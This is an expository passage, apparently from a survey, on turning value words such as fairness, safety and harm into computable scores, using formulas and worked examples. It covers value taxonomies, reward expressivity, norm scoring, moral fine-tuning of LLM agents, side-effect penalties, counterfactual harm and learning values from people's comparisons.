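For $p_3$, that degree depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the actual division of tasks and a perfectly even one, and on a threshold $\epsilon$ for how large a gap is tolerable. The score falls from 1 to 0 as the gap grows to $\epsilon$, and from 0 to −1 as it grows from there to its maximum. If four volunteers carry out 4, 2, 2 and 2 of ten tasks, the gap is about 0.054 as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the measures that Osman and d'Inverno suggest. With a threshold of 0.1, the score is 0.46 and the division counts as fair. With a threshold of 0.05, the score is just below zero and the same division counts as slightly unfair, so the choice of threshold partly determines what "even" means.

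Osman and d'Inverno's own example is a community that uses $p_1$, with an importance of 1, and $p_3$, with an importance of 0.5. It has incentives for volunteering, which work moderately well, and strict rules for spreading the tasks, which work very well. They assume satisfaction degrees of 0.5 and 0.9, so the alignment with fairness is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9}{2} = 0.475.$$

All four inputs are invented, and the result is hard to interpret. Osman and d'Inverno describe the method as a weighted average, but it divides by the number of properties. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the total importance, 1.5, and give 0.633. With their method, even perfect behaviour could score only 0.75 here. If the community used only $p_1$, its score would be 0.5. Adding the division of work lowers the score to 0.475, even though that is what the community does best.

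This would affect a comparison between the scores of two communities that use different properties, but not one between two sets of rules under the same taxonomy, where the denominator is the same.

### Why keep the labels?

The formula for the score contains only properties, so words such as "reciprocity" and "fair treatment", and the importance numbers on their nodes, have no effect on the result. Osman and d'Inverno acknowledge that a machine may need only the properties to keep behaviour aligned, but they keep the labels because of what happened with the second community.

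If the app had contained only $p_1$, the organisers of the scheme for older people could have deleted the rule about requests and offers because it didn't suit them, but they would have had no indication of what it was for or what to put in its place. With the labels, they can see that the rule is one way of being reciprocal, that reciprocity is one way of being fair, and that their objection is to reciprocity. They can then keep "fairness" and look for another branch beneath it. The labels also help people share the work, since users can discuss the ideas while engineers write the properties.

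Van de Poel suggested this same use for his hierarchy in the 2018 lecture. Stakeholders may produce very different hierarchies for the same product, and comparing them shows whether the stakeholders disagree about what a value is, about a norm, about a requirement or about trade-offs between values.

People can also use the labels to check the formulas, though Osman and d'Inverno don't mention this use. Their formula for balanced give and take needs such a check.

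### An inequality that points the wrong way

In words, the rule is that a member "does not ask for help more than what they volunteer". The formal definition of a taxonomy gives a matching example of a property, in which the number of offers is greater than the number of requests. But when Osman and d'Inverno write out $p_1$, they print

$$p_1 = \frac{\text{requests}}{\text{offers}} > 1.$$

A member who has asked for help ten times and offered it twice has a ratio of 5 and passes, while one who has asked twice and offered ten times has a ratio of 0.2 and fails. Property $p_2$ has the same problem, except that it uses help given instead of offers.

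The satisfaction score points the same way. If $R$ is the ratio of requests to offers,

$$sd(p_1) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{R - 1}{R_{\max} - 1} & \text{if } R > 1 \\[2ex] R - 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest ratio that the designers allow for. With a maximum of 9, the member who mostly takes scores 0.5 and the member who mostly gives scores −0.8. The accompanying text confirms that a larger ratio means higher satisfaction, so the inequality sign isn't the only thing to have gone astray.

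The printed formula also conflicts with the sample score, where incentives to volunteer are supposed to explain why $p_1$ reaches 0.5. Under the formula, more offers of help would lower the score. A score of 0.5 would mean that community members ask for help five times as often as they offer it, again with a maximum of 9.

The formula probably swaps requests and offers by mistake, since the sentences around it describe the opposite rule. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), the shorter version for a conference on multiagent systems, contains the same property and score, as does a version that Osman and d'Inverno dated February 2026. They offer the formulas only as simple illustrations, so the mistake may never have affected anyone who uses the app.

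Still, the printed version meets the model's one condition for properties, that a computer can verify them. A program could give every member a definite score, except those who have never offered help, whose ratio has a zero denominator. The error shows up only when someone compares the formula with the label above it and checks, as in van de Poel's test, whether a member who passes is an instance of what the label means. Checking one greedy member and one generous member is enough to reveal the error.

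Swapping requests and offers in the ratio gives both members' scores the correct sign. But the corrected score keeps rising as a member gives more and asks for less. A member who offers help as often as they ask for it gets a neutral score of 0, while one who makes five offers for every request scores 0.5. The score therefore doesn't match its label, "balanced give and take", though it might suit an organiser who is short of volunteers.

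## Should a value be measured on states, actions, histories or what would have happened otherwise?

A hospital that wants its delivery robot to be safe could ground "safety" in states, by counting how often the robot is moving fast with a person half a metre away. It could use actions instead, with rules such as never entering an occupied lift. It could look at whole histories, since waking the same ward every night may be worse than waking two wards in turn. Or it could compare what happened with what would have happened if the robot had stayed at its charging station. The choice limits which preferences the hospital can express and determines what information the program needs to compute a score.

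### States and cost limits

Values are usually measured on states. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that most work on value-aware agents evaluates outcomes. Sierra and colleagues, for example, use preferences over states. For safety, the simplest version is a set of unsafe states. Each time the robot enters one, 1 is added to its total, and the safest behaviour is the one with the lowest total.

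A robot that never leaves its charging station has a total of zero, so designers often set a limit instead of minimising the cost. A *constrained decision process* asks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost within the limit:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, $J_R$ and $J_C$ are its expected total reward and cost, and $d$ is the limit. Suppose the hospital tolerates one near miss a day and the robot can drive in three ways.

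| Driving style | Deliveries per day | Near misses per day |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 0 |
| Steady | 8 | 1 |
| Fast | 15 | 3 |

Steady driving should come first because it respects the limit and delivers more than slow driving. Fast driving should come last because it breaks the limit. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty per near miss can't produce this order. With a penalty of $\lambda$ deliveries per near miss, slow, steady and fast driving score 5, $8 - \lambda$ and $15 - 3\lambda$. Steady driving then beats slow driving only if $\lambda$ is below 3, and slow driving beats fast driving only if $\lambda$ is above 3⅓.

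The problem is more general than this example. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward at each step is normally a single number that depends only on the current state and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines when one such reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards. It proves that if any single reward can do this, a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. A single reward therefore can't express a hard limit, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. It also can't express a rule that judges a policy by its worst score across the rewards, or one that gives one value strict priority over another.

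The theorem concerns the whole ranking of policies. If only the top policy matters, a designer can always give the agent a reward of 1 for each action that policy would take, provided the policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time. Skalse and Abate consider this test too weak. Learning algorithms rarely find the very best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre ones correctly.

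Cost limits also leave a gap, because they usually apply to an average. The robot could drive slowly for two days and fast on the third. It would average 8.3 deliveries and exactly one near miss a day, which meets the limit and beats steady driving, but patients on the third day probably wouldn't call it safe. An average also treats a sure loss of 1 the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000, whereas people often want extra protection against disasters. Economists model this caution by applying a curved function to the total, so that large losses count disproportionately. Skalse and Abate prove that, here too, no per-step reward can have this effect across all possible trajectories, at least when the agent values the next step at least half as much as the current one. The obstacle is the single reward, and machines can still learn such tasks with specialised algorithms, which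 exist for both limits and risk.

A state doesn't show who brought it about, and no choice of limit will fix that. If a running child nearly collides with the robot, the robot gets the same penalty as if it had nearly run into the child.

### Actions worthy of praise or blame

A rule about actions judges only what the agent does. "Never lie" is an example from ethics, and "never enter an occupied lift" could be one for the robot. Such rules are convenient for a program because it can apply them without predicting consequences.

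*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) defines a value entirely by scores on actions. For each value $v$, every action $a$ has two scores between −1 and 1. $\alpha^+_v(a)$ is how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and $\alpha^-_v(a)$ is how praiseworthy it is to skip it. Negative scores mean blame. An action's definition includes the conditions under which it is possible, so "clean up garbage that blocks the way" and "clean up any garbage in sight" are different actions.

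The two scores are useful because skipping an action isn't always as bad as performing it is good. The robot is expected to brake for a patient as a duty, so braking might score 0 for safety and failing to brake −1. Fetching a nurse to mop up a spill is a favour, so it might score 0.5, and not fetching one 0. A single score would make the duty and the favour harder to tell apart.

The scores for actions then produce scores for norms. Obliging agents to perform an action promotes the value by

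$$\frac{\alpha^+_v(a) - \alpha^-_v(a)}{2}.$$

Prohibiting an action has the opposite effect to obliging it. Permitting it counts for a fraction of obliging it, and the decision-maker chooses that fraction. Serramia and colleagues illustrate this with agents who find garbage on their path, where civility ranks above timeliness. Cleaning up garbage that blocks the way scores 0.8 for civility and leaving it scores 0, so obliging agents to clean it up promotes civility by 0.4.

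| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total, civility weighted 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up garbage that blocks the way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean up all garbage in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| May kick garbage out of the way | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The first norm scores highest. The designers ranked civility first, and a formula turned that ranking into weights of 2 and 1, although nobody in the example judged civility to be twice as important. With equal weights, permission to kick the garbage aside would score highest.

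The model also requires that performing an action and skipping it never both be blameworthy under the same value. This excludes some real dilemmas. An automated bus may have to either hit a cyclist or brake so hard that standing passengers fall over. Both are bad for safety, but under this definition, if not braking is blameworthy, braking has to score at least 0.

Serramia and colleagues take scores for actions from the 2017 European Values Study. They treat the opinions of people who find religion important as the judgements of the value "religion", and everyone else's as the judgements of "permissiveness". In Albania, divorce then scores −0.18 on permissiveness and adoption by same-sex couples scores −0.58, so a value called permissiveness favours prohibiting both. Serramia and colleagues conclude that Albanians and Swedes interpret the values in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is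 that the scores measure what less religious Albanians think of divorce and adoption, whatever they think of permissiveness. The case study is only meant as an illustration, but it shows how easily a score for an action can fail to measure the value it is named after.

Grounding a value in actions doesn't make its rules absolute, either. Serramia and colleagues add the scores up, an approach they describe as "inherently utilitarian", so a large enough gain in timeliness could outweigh a lie. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rank the values instead, in work on reinforcement learning that *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) reviews. Their agent has a separate reward for each value and maximises the highest-ranked one first, then the next, a strict priority that a single reward can't fully reproduce. The agent's own goal, which they call "achievement", never ranks first.

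The same review criticises the more common design, in which an agent pursues an ordinary goal under ethical constraints. It argues that such an agent has no moral reward function, so we have no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral or immoral. That may be right as moral theory, but it matters less for grounding, because a hospital can check whether its robot stays out of occupied lifts without deciding whether staying out is a moral act.

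### Training language models on actions or consequences

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) compare the two kinds of grounding in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a language model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Typical payoffs are 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a player who defects against a cooperator, who gets 0. Within a round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two cooperators each score more than two defectors.

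Most alignment training relies on people's preferences between outputs, which leaves the values implicit. Here the values are explicit in the reward:

- The *selfish* reward is the player's own payoff.
- The *deontological* reward is a penalty for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise.
- The *utilitarian* reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.
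- A mixed reward combines the player's own payoff with the deontological penalty.

Both moral rewards discourage betraying a cooperator, but they differ on how to treat a defector. With the payoffs above, the total is 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating therefore always adds 2 to the total, and a utilitarian agent should keep cooperating even with an opponent who exploits it every time. The deontological reward is zero whatever the agent does to a defector, so it permits both retaliation and forgiveness. In the mixed reward, a penalty smaller than 1 would leave betrayal profitable, because betraying a cooperator gains the agent 1 in that round.

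The training shifted the model's play towards the moral strategies, and it could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. When Tennant and colleagues tried the models on four other two-player games, only some of the strategies carried over. This is awkward for a grounding in consequences, because "increase the total" should apply to any game with payoffs. A model can earn the full reward in the prisoner's dilemma by learning only "pick the cooperative move", which is the wrong choice in a game where both players gain most from the other move.

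*MoralReason* (2025) raises a similar objection. The test games resemble the training game, and training took many steps, so good results in them are weak evidence that the model learned a principle. The reward also depends only on the final choice, not the reasoning that led to it, which makes it hard to tell which principle, if any, the model applied.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) avoids trial and error by calculating the best strategies under two utility functions and fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of them. One function is purely selfish. The other follows *homo moralis*, an economic model of a person who gives some weight $\kappa$ to the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3, while defecting is worth $4(1-\kappa) + 1\kappa = 4 - 3\kappa$, so the agent cooperates once $\kappa$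 exceeds one third. This function values an action partly by what would happen if everyone took it, so it is neither a rule about actions nor a score for their actual consequences alone.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested several models from the first half of 2025, without such training, in repeated games with a moral context. None behaved morally throughout when doing so lowered their payoff. They did worst in the prisoner's dilemma and against opponents who behaved badly. Newer models may well do better, but these results are a reason to test an action rule in cases where breaking it raises the payoff, as well as in easy cases.

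### Histories and taking turns

The deontological rule depends on the past, since an agent can follow it only if it knows the opponent's last move. Many safety judgements also depend on the past. For example, whether a technician can spend another hour in a radiation area depends on the dose they have already received this year.

Fairness provides the simplest proof that scores for single steps can fail here. Suppose that either A or B gets a good each day and nothing else changes, so every day starts in the same state. Let $r(A)$ be the score for a day on which A gets the good, and $r(B)$ the score for a day on which B does. Taking turns should beat giving both goods to A, and it should also beat giving both to B:

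$$r(A) + r(B) > r(A) + r(A) \;\Rightarrow\; r(B) > r(A)$$

$$r(A) + r(B) > r(B) + r(B) \;\Rightarrow\; r(A) > r(B)$$

They can't both be true, so no choice of scores ranks taking turns highest. Giving the second day less weight doesn't help, because the same terms still cancel. Adding a clock, so that scores can differ by day, doesn't help either if the order BA must also count as fair. AB beats AA only if B scores more than A on the second day, and BA beats BB only if A scores more than B that day. The argument applies equally to burdens, such as which of two wards the robot wakes at night.

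Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved results of this kind for tasks in general. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it never changes direction. A reward that makes "always north" and "always east" equally good also makes it equally good to switch between them. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and nearly every setting they tried included some sets that no reward could single out. For any finite environment that the designer knows completely, their algorithm either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

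One solution is to use several rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a reward with several dimensions can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate ones. The other is to put the missing history into the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) mentions that a simple enlargement of the state can resolve a counterexample from Abel and colleagues. For taking turns, the state only needs to record who got the good yesterday, and the reward is 1 whenever today's recipient is someone else. AB and BA then get 1, while AA and BB get 0.

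In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) work out when this repair is possible. A designer first chooses a measure of how well each person has done so far, such as the number of doughnuts they have received. A finite memory can supply that measure if and only if the measure has finitely many possible values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states could keep track of them. A record of yesterday's recipient meets this condition, but a tally that can grow forever does not. In practice, most processes end before the memory runs out. For example, dividing 24 doughnuts among three children involves 2,925 possible tallies, including those where some doughnuts have yet to be handed out.

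Learning what to do for each of these would take a lot of experience, so Alamdari and colleagues reuse each experience. After their algorithm hands out a doughnut, it also calculates what the result would have been if the earlier tallies had been different, and learns from those imagined cases. In a simulated doughnut shop with five customers, it shared the doughnuts out better than the other learning methods they tried.

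Even with a memory in place, someone has to decide when to check it. Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for sending 20,000 vaccine doses a month to two countries. One plan sends everything to the first country for two months, then everything to the second for two months. The other splits each shipment equally. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, so a score for the final state, like the one in Montes and Sierra's tax simulation, is the same for both plans. If the totals are checked monthly, the gap between the countries is 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 0 doses under the first plan, and always 0 under the second. The people who waited for their doses would presumably prefer the monthly check.

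The cost of remembering grows with time. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, look at tallies that never forget. If ten people can each gain up to 1 unit per step for 10,000 steps, tallies in whole units need a grid of $10{,}000^{10}$, or $10^{40}$, cells. Their remedy is to let the past fade:

$$Z_i^t = \gamma_p Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t,$$

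where $u_i^t$ is what person $i$ gains at step $t$ and $Z_i^t$ is the faded tally. With $\gamma_p = 0.99$, a tally can never exceed 100, however long the process runs. The grid shrinks to $10^{20}$ cells, which is still enormous but no longer grows.

In their experiment, a program distributes two items per step among ten agents, two of whom always have a high need for them. A program with a perfect memory learned to be fair in episodes of up to 500 steps. In episodes of 10,000 steps, it was no fairer than a program with no memory, while programs with a fading memory still kept inequality low. Each program trained for a million steps, so it completed only about a hundred of the 10,000-step episodes.

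Fading also changes what the value word means. With a factor of 0.99, an advantage from 69 steps ago counts half as much as one from the current step. Kumar and Yeoh defend this with evidence that people's sense of fairness fades too, and with an example in which Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. Without fading, Bob would get everything until he caught up, which seems hard on Alice. But in their experiments, the preferred factor was whichever made learning work, which was 0.9 for one measure of welfare and 0.99 for another. Neither number was based on people's views about how long a grievance should last. Fading would be dangerous for the technician's radiation dose, because the limit applies to the year's total.

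### What would have happened otherwise

Even a complete history contains only what happened, and some safety requirements are about what could have happened. Skalse and Abate call tasks with such requirements *modal*, and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". The robot must remain able to go back, even if it never does. If it is in a storeroom with the door shut, whether it satisfies the instruction depends on whether the door opens from inside, which can't be determined from the robot's position alone.

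For any one environment, a designer could list all the states from which the robot can get back and reward it for staying in them. Skalse and Abate prove that no single list of rewards works in every environment, unless the task isn't really modal. The program therefore needs a model of how the world responds to actions, but the grounding may transfer better to new environments. If a simulation is slightly wrong, a robot that learned in it to avoid states from which an accident could quickly follow has more margin for error than one that learned only to avoid accidents.

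Research on side effects made this idea measurable. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. It compares the actual state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, the one the world would be in otherwise, and penalises the agent for every state that has become harder to reach:

$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x; s)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $s$ and 0 if it can't. Another version gives partial credit for states that take longer to reach. Suppose the robot breaks a vase, and the vase is intact in half of all possible states. If the robot could have reached all of those states before and can't reach any of them now, the penalty is 0.5, without anyone having to specify that vases matter.

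*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, possibly at random, and the penalty for an action is how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. Apart from scaling, it is

$$\sum_{i} \big| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \big|,$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could do at goal $i$ after taking action $a$, or after the null action $\varnothing$. Gains count as well as losses. A robot that acquires a master key has broken nothing, but it can now do much more than before, and this measure penalises it for that.

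Both measures depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was in the morning, the robot gets a penalty when patients eat their lunch, so it has a reason to stop them. If it is the world as it would be had the robot never acted, the robot may have a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so after collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive. It also removes any incentive to turn off a tap that the robot left running, because the baseline then includes the flood. The choice of baseline determines which effects count as the robot's doing, and the formula doesn't settle that choice.

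Definitions of harm apply the same kind of comparison to people. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are identical, but many doctors would refuse the second treatment because it kills some people who would have lived without it.

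To capture this, Richens and colleagues compare each patient's outcome with the outcome the same patient would have had under a default action, here no treatment, and count only the losses:

$$\text{harm}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{a}\big)\big].$$

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the first treatment causes no harm, because it leaves nobody worse off. The second kills 20% of patients. If the allergy is equally common among patients who would and would not have recovered untreated, half of those killed would have lived without treatment, so the expected harm is 0.1.

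Harm depends on what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, which nobody can observe. Survival rates of 50% without the treatment and 80% with it are compatible with a harm of 0, if the allergy kills only patients who would have died untreated, or 0.2, if it kills only patients who would have lived. Comparing survival rates in a trial can't establish which value is right, however many patients take part. Calculating the harm also requires a causal model of how the disease and the allergy work.

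Simply comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise can also give the wrong verdict, even with a perfect model. Suppose a robot gives a patient a fatal dose of the wrong drug, and a nurse would have made the same mistake a minute later. The patient would have died anyway, so by this measure the robot did no harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern ask instead whether the act caused the bad outcome. Their account of causation allows some facts to stay fixed while the act changes. If we hold fixed the fact that the nurse never gave a dose, the patient would have lived without the robot's error, so the error caused the death and counts as harm.

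They also require the outcome to be worse than a default level of wellbeing. Without this condition, keeping your golf clubs when you could have given them to a friend would count as harming the friend. In a less obvious case, a hospital robot doesn't fetch a drug that would have eased someone's pain. Whether it harmed them depends on whether the default is being in pain or receiving normal care. A causal model can represent what would have happened in either case, but it doesn't determine which outcome people are entitled to expect.

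Causal judgements can also be used to score actions. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022) presents a learning algorithm that uses a causal model to change the agent's reward so that the agent avoids blameworthy actions. The algorithm derives the blame for each action from what the action would bring about, whereas Serramia and colleagues need someone to supply it in advance. The designer therefore doesn't have to score every action, but each score is only as reliable as the causal model.

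## Can the meaning of a value word be learned from people's judgements?

Few people could write a formula for how sustainable a car trip is, but many could say which of two trips was more sustainable. Learning methods collect these comparisons and search for a scoring rule that reproduces them, so no designer has to write the rule by hand.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this in two steps in their 2026 article on individual agents, which contains the car trip example. The first step is to learn what the value words mean. Experts compare trajectories with respect to one value at a time, and a neural network learns a reward function for each value from these comparisons. The second step is to learn how much each value matters to a particular agent, by observing what the agent does and looking for weights that would explain it.

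The method assumes that a trajectory's score is the sum of its steps' scores, so it can't learn that taking turns is fair unless the state records whose turn it was.

### Why watching the best choices is not enough

A simpler plan would be to observe a driver who cares only about sustainability and find a reward function that scores this driver's routes highest. This method, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers rewards from behaviour, but many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of an expert who can take action *a*, *b* or *c* and always takes *a*. Any reward function that scores *a* highest fits this observation, whether it scores *b* almost as high as *a* or lower than *c*.

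The missing information matters when values conflict, because the best compromise is often second best on one of them, as the highway was in the car trip.

Comparisons fill the gap, since an expert can also compare b with c. But a weighted sum needs distances as well as rankings, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask for graded comparisons. For trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$, the expert gives a number $y$ between 0 and 1, which should equal

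$$y = \frac{e^{A_v(\tau)}}{e^{A_v(\tau)} + e^{A_v(\tau')}}.$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It usually gives the probability that someone prefers one option to another, but here it measures how large the difference between them is. Two equally good routes would give 0.5. The city route scored −2.0 for sustainability and the highway −1.2, so comparing the city route with the highway should give 0.31. For efficiency, they scored −1.8 and −2.1, so the same comparison should give 0.57.

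The network starts with arbitrary scores and applies the same formula to them, which gives its own prediction $p$ for each pair. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(\tau, \tau', y) \in D} \big[\, y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) \,\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when $p$ equals $y$. If the network rates the two routes as equally sustainable, $p$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. As training lowers the city's score relative to the highway's, $p$ falls to 0.31 and the loss to 0.619, the minimum for this pair.

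### What the method can guarantee

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three results about the learned scores. The first is that they equal the true scores plus a constant if training reaches the lowest possible loss and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories in the data. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so each comparison fixes one difference and the chain fixes the rest. The constant doesn't affect how the options compare, since it raises them all equally.

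Stretching or shrinking the scores is more dangerous, because it acts like the change of units in the car trip. The second result is that everyone's ranking of the options stays the same if the learned scores differ from the true ones by a positive factor, provided the factor is the same for every value. Suppose a learner ranks all routes correctly on both values, but its sustainability scores are half their true size, −1.0 for the city and −0.6 for the highway. For the traveller with weights of 2 and 1, the true totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, but the learned totals are −4.6 and −4.8. The learner therefore recommends the city route when the highway is better for this traveller.

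Halving the weight on sustainability would have produced exactly the same totals, so only the graded answers keep meaning and importance apart.

This requires experts to judge sustainability more precisely than people probably can. In this example, the recommendation changes once the answer for sustainability rises above about 0.35, so an expert who said 0.36 instead of 0.31 would send the traveller through the city centre.

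Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest replacing the scores with something easier to collect, people's ratings of each trajectory on a scale from 1 to some maximum. A value rated on a longer scale would count for more in every weighted sum, because the best and worst trips differ by 4 on a five-point scale and by 9 on a ten-point scale. Using one scale for all values avoids this, though what a point means still depends on how the raters interpret it.

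The third result applies to trajectories that nobody has compared, for which the first result gives no guarantee. If the true reward is a weighted sum of $p$ observable features, comparisons among $p + 1$ well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover it exactly. For example, if the features are time and fuel, comparisons among three well-chosen trips are enough.

"Well-chosen" means that the three trips must not lie on a straight line when plotted by time and fuel. If they did, each extra minute would always burn the same extra fuel, and nobody could tell from the comparisons whether the experts were judging fuel or time. Large datasets can have the same defect. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that a learner may tie a value to an attribute that only happens to accompany it in the data.

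### Firefighters and roads

The first test takes place in a simulated high-rise fire. The values are *professionalism*, which means following good firefighting practice, and *proximity*, which means saving as many lives as possible, whatever the consequences. The designers wrote a table that scores each action on both values. For example, preparing the equipment when it isn't ready scores 0.5 for professionalism and −0.1 for proximity.

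For each value, a program generated 10,000 pairs of trajectories and calculated the graded answers from the table. A network learned from these pairs and answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then drew 1,000 random pairs and combined the two values with six sets of weights. The learned scores ranked 98.7% to 99.5% of the pairs the same way as the true scores.

The second test uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values. Sustainability depends on fuel and efficiency on travel time, while comfort is lower on faster roads. The learned scores agreed with the true ones on every pair. But the task was fairly simple, because the model's only inputs were fuel, time and the comfort cost, and it only had to learn which one matched each value.

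The designers also gave both networks a lot of help with the scale, so the problem of mismatched units had little chance to arise. The firefighter network could only produce scores between −1 and 1, the exact range of the true scores. In the road network, the weights on the three inputs had to add up to 1.

In both tests, the designers' own formula took the place of the expert and produced consistent values to many decimal places for every question. The results show that the algorithm can recover a known answer. This was sensible to check first, but it leaves open whether people's judgements contain a comparable answer.

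A learner that does its job perfectly will also copy the designers' mistakes. According to the article, evacuating people during an intense fire is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the state of the building. But the printed score for professionalism is

$$1 - 0.2 \times \text{fire intensity} - 0.1 \times \text{knowledge},$$

where knowledge is 1 if it is good and 0 if it is poor. Knowing the building well therefore makes an evacuation slightly *less* professional. A network that reproduced this would get full marks, because the test compares it with the table and not with anyone's idea of professionalism.

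### Reading importance from behaviour

In the second step, the algorithm guesses an agent's weights and works out how an agent with those weights would behave. It compares how often this imagined agent and the real one take each action in each state, adjusts the weights, and repeats. For the simulated firefighters, the weights it found were within 0.002 of the true ones. It had the advantage of using each agent's complete policy, whereas with people it would have only a sample of behaviour.

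On the roads, it matched the drivers' routes perfectly and still got some of their weights wrong:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between the values. Fast roads also use less fuel in this simulation, so a driver who likes speed and one who cares about the environment can take the same trips. It probably also matters that these drivers always took their best route. The simulated firefighters sometimes chose a second-best action, and did so more often when it was nearly as good as the best, so their choices reveal more about how they weighed the values. Observing only best choices can therefore leave a value's importance uncertain, as well as its meaning.

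This may be harmless in a navigation app, at least until the driver buys a hybrid that uses little fuel in slow traffic. But as a description of the driver, the weights are wrong from the start, because they indicate an interest in sustainability that the driver doesn't have.

### Coherence and learning from a society

When many people supply the comparisons, a learner needs some measure of how well one shared grounding fits them all. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call theirs *coherence*. For a value $v$ and a group of people $J$, it is

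$$\mathrm{Chr}(\preccurlyeq_v) = 1 - \frac{1}{|J|} \sum_{j \in J} d_j(\preccurlyeq_v, \preccurlyeq_{v,j}).$$

Here $\preccurlyeq_v$ is the shared ranking, $\preccurlyeq_{v,j}$ is person $j$'s own ranking, and $d_j$ is the share of the pairs judged by $j$ on which the two rankings differ. If a shared grounding for comfort agrees with Ana on nine pairs out of ten and with Ben on six, its coherence is 0.75. Ranking each pair by coin toss would give about 0.5 if there are no ties. The coherence of a whole grounding function is the average over its values. Because coherence is an average, it is 0.9 both when ten people each disagree with a tenth of the rankings and when nine always agree and one never does.

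The 2025 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applies this to real decisions. In a Swiss survey, 388 train travellers each chose nine times between two connections that differed in price, travel time, number of changes and how often the trains ran. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. They also defined the values themselves, counting a connection as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. Nobody asked the travellers which connection they thought more comfortable, so the coherence of 1.000 means only that the networks reproduced the researchers' rules.

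The rule for comfort left 28% of the pairs unlabelled, because one connection had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains. The algorithm trained the groundings and the weights together. When it had to describe all the travellers with a single set of weights, it put almost all the weight on comfort and almost none on time or money. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it exploited the unlabelled pairs. The comfort network also received prices and travel times as inputs, so it could rank those pairs in whatever way best predicted the travellers' choices. "Comfort" would then partly mean "what these people chose", and a perfect coherence score wouldn't reveal this, because coherence is calculated only from the labelled pairs.

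Dividing the travellers into three groups gave more believable results. About 262 still seemed to care mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about money. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared about time, compared with 9% of the whole sample, although the algorithm had no information about why people were travelling. This is some evidence that the weights reflected real differences between people.

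The 2026 extension by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues uses trajectories instead of single choices. Each agent says which of two trajectories promotes a value more, or that they promote it equally, but not how large the difference is. During training, the algorithm also collects new judgements about the kinds of behaviour it is currently learning. Otherwise, a grounding might fit the original examples but fail on the trajectories that matter most.

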